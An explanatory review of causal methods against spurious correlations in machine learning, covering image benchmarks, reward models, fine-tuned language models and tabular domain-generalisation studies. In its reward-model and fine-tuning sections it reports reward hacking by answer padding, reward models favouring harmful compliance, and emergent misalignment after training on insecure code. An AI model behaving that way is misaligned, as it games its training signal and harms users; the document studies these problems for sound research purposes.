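Balancing works for a causal reason. If land and water are equally common behind each kind of bird, the data look as though someone had assigned the backgrounds at random. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same balancing from the adjustment formula. It weights each example by 1 / P(c | s), where c is the causal feature and s the spurious one. Suppose a training set has 100 zeros, 90 of them red, and 100 ones, 90 of them green. Each red zero gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about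 1.1, and each green zero gets 1/0.1, or 10. The red zeros and the green zeros then each have a total weight of 100, as do the red ones and the green ones. Ordinary rebalancing of the four groups would give the same relative weights.

The causal derivation adds something when nobody has recorded the spurious feature. Qin and colleagues estimate the feature by applying a Fourier transform to the images and clustering the results, and they report consistent improvements when they add the weights to existing methods. If the clusters captured shape instead of colour, the weights would balance the wrong feature, and the causal formula would not reveal the mistake.

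### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that fails on mismatched images might never have learned what the birds look like, or it might have learned this but given the background too much weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them both on the original images and on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

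| Training images | Test: original images | Test: birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched image in training scored 38.4% on the original images, but 94.0% when the backgrounds were removed. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the networks trained without a shortcut. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That may have helped, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

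The network in the bottom row trained on grey backgrounds, so it had no background shortcut to learn. It still scored only 75.2% on the original images, close to the 73.8% scored by the network trained with a 95% match. Low accuracy on mismatched images can therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a learned shortcut.

If a network has already learned the right features, it may not need to be retrained in full. A classifier's last layer computes weighted sums of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only the last layer's weights, using a small dataset in which the groups are balanced. They report that this matches or beats the best methods of 2022 on standard benchmarks, with a fraction of the computation.

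They tested the limits of the idea with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They then fitted a new last layer on balanced data and measured how well it could classify the bottom half from the network's features. Blanking out the top half instead would have been an unfair test, because an empty space resembles a 1 more than a 0.

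When the planted correlation was 100%, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but the new last layer still recovered the harder feature well when it was another digit or an item of clothing. It did much worse with cars and trucks, where the two features differed most in difficulty. At 95% and 99%, it came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of image. Networks trained on coloured digits gave a similar result: shape could still be read from networks that had scored 0% on the worst group.

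These results suggest that networks often learn the right feature but weight it badly, which is a milder problem than never learning it. Retraining the last layer still requires balanced data, so someone has to know what to balance. It also leaves the shortcut in the features, so the new last layer can still use it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

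### Backgrounds that training never mixes

Waterbirds contains a few mismatched images, which balancing methods can use. Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark from Lynch and colleagues, has none. It contains about 152,000 computer-generated photographs of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery. In the one-to-one versions, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images all share one background. In one version, the training images usually show bulldogs in the desert and labradors on dirt, and the test images swap the two backgrounds. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share a pair of backgrounds in training and appear against the other pair in the test images.

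The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Guessing would give 25%.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average over six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| Worst-group training | 60.9% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 63.8% | 44.5% | 60.6% |
| MMD-AAE (best average) | 72.6% | 58.3% | 71.9% |

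Worst-group training gained almost nothing on average, presumably because reweighting cannot supply a bulldog on dirt when the training data contain none. Invariant risk minimisation did slightly worse than standard training, even though the two one-to-one training environments differ in the way it is supposed to exploit. The comparison if anything favoured it, since Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly standard training did. MMD-AAE pushes the features from different environments towards the same distribution, and two other methods that do something similar averaged above 70%.

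This result is much less favourable to invariant risk minimisation than the one on coloured digits. Fokoué still presents the method in 2026 as the remedy for changing conditions, but on theoretical grounds. Khanzadeh and colleagues planted a hue in their 2026 digit experiment to test a way of diagnosing shortcuts, not of training them out. The comparisons of training methods above date from 2019 to 2024 and use networks that are small by current standards. Larger networks alone may not solve the problem, since Lynch and colleagues found that they sometimes improved accuracy, but not consistently across methods.

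## Experiments on reward models and fine-tuned language models

The classifiers above learned from labels. Chatbot developers often train on human preferences instead, and these can contain spurious correlations too. Developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question, then train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to agree with the choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

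P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A simpler option is best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose people prefer the answer with more correct information, which is also the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that scored only length would agree with people 70% of the time. But a chatbot trained on those scores could raise them by padding its answers without adding information, which researchers call reward hacking. The training would then break the correlation between length and preference, even if the questions stayed the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on reward models that favour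 length, particular formats such as lists, or agreement with the user.

Raters may also like long answers for their own sake. Length then has a causal effect on the choices in the training data, even though it doesn't make an answer correct. Whether length counts as spurious depends on whether the reward model is meant to predict the choices raters made or the choices the developer wishes they had made. The developer cannot determine the right target from the preference data.

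### Adding pairs with a known difference

Srivastava and colleagues propose a method called Crome. In its causal diagram, the question and the writer's habits shape the text of the answer. The text has causal attributes, such as accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. True quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The two kinds of attribute can still correlate, for example if careful writers also like bullet points.

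Crome adds new pairs of answers to the training data. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer. For each attribute, the model rewrites a rejected answer to improve that attribute, or a preferred answer to worsen it, changing as little else as possible. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the rewrite as better if the instruction was to improve the answer, or worse if the instruction was to worsen it, so nobody has to compare the two.

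Other pairs are meant to teach the reward model to ignore spurious attributes. Crome makes these pairs by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Both answers are useless for that question, so neither should score higher for being longer or better formatted. Because Crome does not edit the spurious attributes themselves, nobody has to list them in advance.

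A reward model can satisfy all of these ties and still reward bullet points. For example, it could multiply an answer's relevance by the sum of its quality and a bonus for bullet points. When the question is unrelated, relevance is zero and every answer gets the same score, as the ties require, but the model still adds the bonus when the question matches the answer. Srivastava and colleagues write that training on the ties teaches the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

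The Crome experiments used UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, for training and compared Crome with two baselines. One used only the original pairs. The other, RRM, adds pairs that mix answers from different questions, but does not target any particular attribute. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better answer higher, using the Gemma-2-9B version that reads both answers together. RewardBench is a standard set of answer pairs, and reWordBench alters those pairs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or adding quotation marks.

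| Test | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, all | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome was no better on new pairs from the training source but clearly better elsewhere, as we would expect if it relied less on unstable correlations. But it already had much of its reWordBench lead on the unaltered benchmark. From the unaltered benchmark to reWordBench, accuracy fell by 21 points for the model trained on the original pairs, 18 for RRM and 15 for Crome. Srivastava and colleagues also report another average on which the gap is narrower, with a relative fall of 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM.

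RRM's final training set is about as large as Crome's, roughly 3.5 times the size of the original, so the number of pairs does not explain Crome's extra gain. The gain could still come from information about answer quality in Gemini's rewrites, which the reward model learns from. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B to write the pairs, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters. But Gemma-3-27B is still three times as large as the reward model it helps to train, so its rewrites could provide the same kind of information. A baseline in which the same language model made answers better or worse, without targeting one attribute at a time, would separate the two explanations.

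The experiments compared different kinds of ties. Every version with ties beat the version with quality edits alone. Unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style. That makes sense, because those ties cover style differences between relevant answers, where a model trained on unrelated-question ties would still reward bullet points.

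Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which the reward model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is selected. A larger N therefore relies more heavily on the reward model. They measured how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request. As N rose from 2 to 32, this rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the reward model trained on the original pairs. With Crome it still rose, but by less, from 32.2% to 39.4%.

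Crome uses a language model to list the attributes that count as quality. For a question that asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is a fair criterion there because the user asked for a table, but if the language model listed it where it did not matter, the quality edits would teach the reward model the preference they were supposed to prevent. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of spurious attributes has little effect on the error. The proof assumes perfect edits that leave every spurious attribute unchanged, but they acknowledge that real edits to clarity, for example, may also change length.

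### Discarding a named attribute

Ng and colleagues aim to give the reward model only the hidden variables that are independent of an attribute the developer names. In their diagram, the attribute influences all the other hidden variables, which may also depend on the independent ones.

The method is guaranteed to recover exactly the information in the independent variables only if the mapping from hidden variables to text is invertible and the model matches the data distribution exactly. Any event that depends on the influenced variables must also have a different probability under at least two values of the attribute. Two values can be enough, whereas an earlier result needed at least 2n + 1 values for n influenced variables.

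In practice, they train a network to compress each text into a small set of variables and reconstruct the text from them. The network uses two older language models, BERT to read the text and GPT-2 to write it back. An extra penalty discourages dependence between the attribute and the variables to be kept.

In one test, some answers to factual questions included the phrase "Yes, you are right." In training, 80% of the answers with the phrase were correct, assuming the two kinds of prompt were equally common. The other test asked for the sentiment of shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Both tests then weakened or reversed the correlation by varying amounts, and the table gives the lowest accuracy across those settings. CRM is an earlier method that penalises dependence on the attribute without first separating the hidden variables.

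| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The standard reward model did worse than random guessing, so the planted correlations clearly misled it. The new method avoided this, but 60% accuracy is still not good for a reward model. On the agreement test, it scored within 5 points of a model trained on data without the phrase, which suggests that the questions were hard for these small networks even without the phrase.

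Ng and colleagues also tested a reward model that keeps all the compressed variables, including the spurious ones. On the shoe reviews, its lowest accuracy was 55%, compared with 60% for the model that keeps only the supposedly clean variables and 31% for the standard model, which works directly from BERT's output. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on discarding the spurious variables. Discarding them did reduce a separate measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15, so the causal separation had some effect of its own.

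The planted correlations also conflict with the intent of the guarantee and may not meet its formal conditions. In the agreement test, 80% of answers with the phrase were correct, but only 40% of those without it. Correctness was therefore not independent of the phrase, and a perfect version of the method could discard correctness, as with completeness and length. The problem is hard to avoid, because an attribute usually becomes a shortcut by correlating with quality.

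### Replacing names with letters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset for one task. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) study reasoning questions whose wording should not affect the answer. In their diagram, the events a question mentions and its logical structure both determine the prompt, but only the structure determines the answer. If a dataset pairs certain events with certain structures, a model can guess the answer from the events. A model may also have learned such associations in its original training.

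To remedy this, Gui and Ji remove the events from the questions. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples that people have corrected, finds the events or objects in each question and replaces them with placeholders. The software then assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so "Every tabby is a cat" might become "Every K is a B". They fine-tune the model on the converted questions and convert new questions the same way before it answers them.

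Qwen2.5-3B, a fairly small language model, was fine-tuned on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles. Some test puzzles used familiar facts, some swapped the terms to give unlikely statements, and some used random strings instead of names. The table shows accuracy after training on both the reasoning steps and the answers.

| Training | Familiar facts | Swapped terms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
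| 100 examples, original words | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| 100 examples, letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 90% of the data, original words | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

With the original words, training on most of the dataset instead of 100 examples barely helped on swapped terms. Using letters instead removed most of the shortcut. With only 100 examples, however, the letters also lowered accuracy on familiar facts by 12 percentage points, although Gui and Ji write that it consistently stays within 3% of standard fine-tuning.

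They also used CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes and effects. With 100 examples, the letters raised accuracy on swapped terms from 68.9% to 78.0%. But the model trained on the original words did no worse on swapped terms than on familiar ones, so there was little sign that it relied on a shortcut. With 90% of the data, the two approaches scored 95.7% and 94.6%. Here the letters mainly seem to have made the task easier to learn from a few examples.

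In an ablation that assigned letters in alphabetical order instead of at random, accuracy rose quickly at first but ended up significantly lower. The diagram predicts this, because a fixed order lets the letters become clues to the structure. Randomising the letters removes those clues, much as randomly assigning a drug in a trial removes confounding.

The ablation supports the idea of breaking the correlation, but the method doesn't estimate a causal effect. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini call it "an anonymizer", and the same procedure could have been invented without drawing a diagram. GPT-4o-mini also helps at test time by anonymizing the questions, which complicates comparisons with models that must read the original question. It would help to know how well a model trained on randomly renamed questions does on ordinary ones.

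The developer decides that names are irrelevant, which is true in these puzzles because each question states all the facts needed to answer it. But if a question asks whether two named drugs are safe together, replacing the names with letters would remove the information needed to answer it. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context.

### Blocking part of a fine-tuning update

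Some spurious correlations show up only when a model is asked questions unrelated to its fine-tuning task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this effect to a common cause, the intentions of whoever made the dataset. Those intentions determined both the task, writing insecure code, and the persona behind the examples, a malicious programmer. Because every example contained both, the model learned the persona along with the task.

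An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this diagram. They kept the insecure code but presented it as educational material, and the broader misalignment did not appear. This is close to intervening on the persona while holding the task fixed. Changing the framing of the training examples may therefore be a simple remedy, but a developer can do that only after noticing the problem.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, tries to find the unwanted factor without labels. It has three steps:

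1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using a small trainable addition to each of many weight matrices.
2. Break each addition down into simple patterns, ordered by size, and record the largest. Each pattern reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again from the original, and remove the recorded pattern from every training update.

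If the pattern were the top-left entry of a matrix, the last step would set that entry of each update to zero and leave the other entries unchanged. The original model's weights along the pattern stay as they were. This is meant to prevent new reliance on the factor without removing anything the model had already learned about it.

A theorem gives conditions under which the largest pattern is the spurious one. The persona must push the weights in the same direction in every example, the task must spread over many directions, and the persona's push must be much stronger than the task's. If a is the average strength of the persona's push, m that of the task's and r the number of directions the task covers, the match between the recorded pattern and the true one is at least

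1 − 2m / (a√r) − a term that shrinks with more examples

A match of 1 is perfect. If the persona's push is five times as strong and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 with unlimited data. If the pushes are equal and the task covers four directions, the lower bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any match.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model was trained on subtly bad medical advice in one test and on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, in the other. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o scored the medical answers for how closely they followed the training style and the financial answers for how much substance they had.

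| Test and measure | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: misaligned answers on other subjects | not reported | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Code: insecure code on request | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical: misaligned answers on other subjects | not reported | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical: match to the training style | not reported | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Finance: right-leaning answers on politics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |
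| Finance: substance of financial answers | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. With those included, the rate was 59.1% for standard fine-tuning on insecure code and still zero for GRASP. In the finance experiment, GRASP more than halved the political drift and did better than standard fine-tuning on substance, but the original model was better than both on each measure, so a developer would have done better not to fine-tune on those posts.

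Two sets of comparisons test how GRASP finds the direction and how it removes it. In the first, the developers found the direction from labelled answers but removed it from the updates as GRASP does. After two passes through the insecure-code data, 3.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for GRASP, although GRASP needed a third pass to reach a similar level on the task. In the second, they used GRASP's own direction but deleted it from the model's internal signals. On the finance data, this reduced the drift less than GRASP did, whether they deleted it during training or during use. On the medical data, deletion during use cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the match to the training style fell to 1.18. Deletion during training left 1.3% misaligned and raised the match to 2.85, so GRASP was not the best on every measure.

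These comparisons are good evidence for GRASP's method of finding and blocking a pattern, but weaker evidence for the causal diagram, because the calculation uses only the size of each pattern. The main results do not include a run that blocks a different pattern, such as the second-largest, which would show how much the results depend on choosing the right one.

GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the largest pattern is unwanted. If a developer fine-tuned a model on a narrow task, such as always replying in French, the largest pattern might be the skill itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees nothing in such cases. They regard this as a strength, because the guarantee of identifying a factor is limited to cases where the assumptions hold. But the algorithm would still block the pattern, along with part of what the developer wanted to teach. The researchers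 suggest inspecting the patterns and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether one is worth removing, so a person would still have to decide what is spurious.

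## Tests on real datasets from different places and populations

In the experiments above, researchers added the spurious correlations and chose how much they would change. Hospitals, states and social groups differ in ways nobody designed, so data from them can show whether causal methods help with the changes developers face in practice.

Early results were discouraging. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which compared 15 training methods on seven image datasets. In one of these, the environments are photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. No method consistently beat standard training by a significant margin, according to the summary in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021). Most of the gains reported on coloured digits also vanished once researchers could no longer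 use the test environment to choose their settings. For a second benchmark, WILDS, researchers tested invariant risk minimisation and one other method on seven datasets. Neither improved on standard training on any of them, and both lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on tumour detection.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including standard training, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the X-rays, none was consistently better than standard training. A few did slightly better on the intensive-care records, but only after the researchers added a strong spurious correlation to the data.

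Each of these algorithms had to find the stable features itself, so a failure could mean that the algorithm selected the wrong features and that a predictor with the right causal features would have done well.

### Sixteen tasks with features sorted by hand

Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem in 2024 by choosing the causal features themselves. They used 16 classification tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tables had named columns, such as age or education, so they could consult published research on what causes what. A medical practitioner also advised them.

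A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The wider "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Anti-causal features had to pass the same strict test in reverse.

In the diabetes task, for example, the model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis, and the domains are groups of people who gave different answers about their race. The 25 features divide as follows:

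- **Causal (4):** education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- **Arguably causal (17, including those 4):** obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and similar features. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase a patient's weight.
- **Anti-causal (6):** conditions that diabetes makes more likely, such as high blood pressure and strokes, and current health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to get.

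The other two features fit none of these groups. In some tasks the strict definition left very little to work with.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| ASSISTments (will a student answer correctly?) | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained nine ordinary methods for tabular data on each set of features. These included neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also tried methods designed for robustness to changing conditions, and five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation. They tuned each method over 50 trials and selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domain, so the new domain did not influence the choice. The main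 results come from about 42,000 trained models.

They measured accuracy in the training domain, accuracy in the new domain, and the difference between the two, which they call the shift gap. If causal features are more stable, models that use them should have a smaller gap, even if they are less accurate overall.

### All features did best in the new domain too

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, up to error bars, though their lead was not necessarily significant in each task. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used only the strictly causal ones in every task, again up to error bars.

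The causal features did not reduce the shift gap either. In seven tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features did better only on hospital mortality, where the model gave the most common answer every time. The accuracy of a constant answer changes only if that answer becomes more or less common, so the small gap there doesn't show that the model learned anything robust. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than give the most common answer. The gaps for all features and for the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

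In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models that used only these features were no more accurate in the training domain than a constant answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five. One possible reason is that accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and 30% of those with high blood pressure do. A model that uses only blood pressure should still answer "no" for everyone, so it is no more accurate than a constant answer. But high blood pressure could raise the risk above 50% for a person whose weight and age already put it at 40%.

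The causal methods need several training domains, which eight tasks provided. They never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and their results typically fell between those of these models and ordinary models trained on the causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the causal methods may have extracted something like the hand-picked features, or may have been poor predictors.

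Algorithms that search for causes usually returned none. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which tests whether variables are independent of one another, did so in four of 14. One cause it returned for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is better described as a result of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their results depended on how they had sorted the features. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset significantly beat the full set except in ASSISTments. There, accuracy in the new domain improved when they removed the feature recording which skill a question tested, such as rounding, even though this feature is causal, since the skill clearly affects whether a student answers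 correctly.

These findings are consistent with the minimax theorem, which assumes that the data include every direct cause and that the mechanism never changes. Nastl and Hardt don't claim otherwise, but they doubt that such assumptions hold in data of this kind. They point out that social scientists expect causal effects to vary. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

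They also offer a simple reason why models that use all features might predict best. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in two domains, the domains differ only in their mix of people, and the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. More features make this condition more plausible, since people who match on 50 features probably have more in common than people who match on four.

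### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not really test causal theory. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's own plots of concept shift for each feature in the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage over using only causal ones (income, public health coverage and voting). Concept shift is a change between domains in how a feature relates to the target.

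Many of the features that shifted most were ones Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and personal income in the coverage task. Many non-causal features barely shifted. A model that used all the features could therefore use stable non-causal ones that were excluded from the causal model.

Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or lacked data on some confounders. Missing data on one cause can make the effect of another look unstable. Suppose that, in every state, 80% of graduates who live near a city have a high income, and 20% of those who live elsewhere do. In one state 75% of graduates live near a city, and in another 25% do. If the data don't record where people live, the link between a degree and income seems to change between the two states, because 65% of graduates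 have a high income in the first and 35% do in the second, even though the mechanism is the same in both.

The plots can't show that this happened, because the mechanism itself might differ between states, as with class sizes in Tennessee and California. In that case, a complete list of causes would not restore stability. Machlanski and colleagues also chose the three tasks with the largest gaps, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 13.

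To show when causal features should win, they generated artificial data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of features that they call non-causal, and s controls how r relates to the target. They trained linear models on data with s = 1. The model with all features was more accurate when the test data also had s = 1, but the model with only x was more accurate when the test data had s = −1.

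We can work out where the ranking changes in a simple version. Suppose r is a single feature independent of x, b = 1, and r and the noise each have variance 1. With unlimited training data, the average squared errors are as follows.

| s in the test data | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal model is already better once the link with r has lost more than half its strength, even if the relationship does not flip. But the equation also produces y from r, so r would normally count as a cause whose effect changes. If x and r swapped names, the numbers would stay the same and the "non-causal" model would win. The test therefore shows that unstable features are harmful, which nobody disputes. It does not show that causal features are the stable ones in practice, and the plots suggest that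 in these three tasks they often were not.

The reply successfully defends the theory, but not the practical advice to keep only causal features. Machlanski and colleagues are right that a set of observed causal features is not the same as the set of all causes, so a theorem about complete sets of causes does not apply to four of the causes of diabetes. In practice, a developer with census or hospital records will usually lack data on some causes too, and cannot check how features behave in a domain that she has no data from. Machlanski and colleagues themselves conclude that causality offers lessons for this problem beyond feature selection.

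### Hidden confounders and sign consistency

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of extra features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In one simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but a hidden factor makes the pooled trend slope downward, as in Simpson's paradox. Standard regression on X learned the wrong slope, and invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training behaved similarly. Adding summary figures for each environment, such as the mean of X, to the regression recovered the right slope. Adding a proxy, a recorded variable that tracks the hidden factor, reduced the error further.

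The same thing happens in the graduate example. Suppose 90% of graduates near a city and 10% of other graduates have a bus pass. Among graduates with a pass, about 78% in the first state and 65% in the second have a high income. Among those without one, about 35% in the first state and 22% in the second do. Holding a pass does not cause a high income, but including it in the data cuts the difference between the states from 30 percentage points to 13.

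Reddy and colleagues measured shifts on eight of the real datasets with mutual information, which is zero if two variables are independent and grows the more one reveals about the other. They report that the features, the target and the relationship between them all shift, and read this as a sign of hidden confounding. Other causes could produce the same pattern, such as different rules for food stamps in each state. Their figures for concept shift also look wrong. A yes-or-no target contains at most 1 bit of information, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. We can check them against their other estimates, because

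concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift − covariate shift

The terms on the right measure how much the environment changes the target, the features among cases with the same target, and the features overall.

| Dataset | Published concept shift | Implied by their other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Public coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
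| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The implied values are still above zero, so the relationship between features and target probably does shift, but much less than the published figures suggest.

The paper also measures what a model's internal representation of the input contains, and splits the information that the output gives about the target into six parts:

output information = conditional informativeness − ½ variation + ½ label shift + ½ feature shift − ½ concept shift − residual

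Conditional informativeness is how much information the representation contains about the target within a single environment. Variation is how much information the representation contains about the environment among cases with the same target, and feature shift is how much it contains about the environment overall. Concept shift is now what the environment adds to a prediction of the target made from the representation. The residual is information about the target that is in the representation but missing from the output.

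Reddy and colleagues claim to prove that the four middle terms cancel under hidden confounding if the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. A model should then learn what predicts the target within each environment, instead of looking only for what is invariant. The proof does not work in general, because it combines two inequalities that can both be true only if each is an equality. Suppose a hidden factor is always 1 in one hospital and 0 in another, and a feature and the target both equal it. The feature predicts the target perfectly across the two hospitals, but neither varies within a hospital, so conditional informativeness is zero. Reddy and colleagues also report that the terms nearly cancelled in their data, which is a weaker, empirical claim.

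Their sign-consistency measure tracks how each part changes as the model gets more features. It compares the causal, arguably causal and full feature sets in pairs, on training and test domains, and gives the fraction of comparisons in which the part moved in the helpful direction, which is up for conditional informativeness and down for concept shift. They describe it as counting how often a part improves when accuracy does, but the formula does not include accuracy. The table, from slides that Reddy and colleagues prepared for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, shows the measure beside average out-of-domain accuracy. VREX is a causal method that penalises differences in loss between environments.

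| Method | Conditional informativeness | Concept shift | Accuracy: causal | Accuracy: arguably causal | Accuracy: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.75 | 0.89 | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Worst-group training | 0.69 | 0.94 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.78 | 0.92 | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
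| VREX | 0.64 | 0.89 | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

More features usually raised conditional informativeness and lowered concept shift, which fits the idea that extra features act as proxies. Invariant risk minimisation scored higher than the ordinary network on both measures but was 8 to 11 points less accurate, so a high score does not guarantee accuracy.

The accuracies also refine Nastl and Hardt's result. Every method did clearly better with all features than with only the strictly causal ones, but three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features. Most of the accuracy lost with the strictly causal set came from leaving out plausible causes. These results are averages over five random settings per method, without tuning. With tuning, on five datasets, the ordinary network averaged 80.9% out of domain and invariant risk minimisation averaged 65.5%.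 On three of those datasets, invariant risk minimisation had the same accuracy to two decimal places in all five runs, as it would if the network always gave the same answer. Its low average may therefore be due more to failed training than to invariance.

*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up paper by Reddy, Verma and colleagues, argues that boosted trees perform well under hidden confounding because they can infer stable environments from the data.

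### Benchmarks that never reverse the correlation

A causal method can gain an advantage only if the correlation it ignores becomes misleading in the test data. This happens with the coloured digits, where colour usually indicates the wrong label in the test environment. If colour still matched the label 80% of the time, a network that relied on the colour shortcut would score 5 percentage points higher than one that relied on shape.

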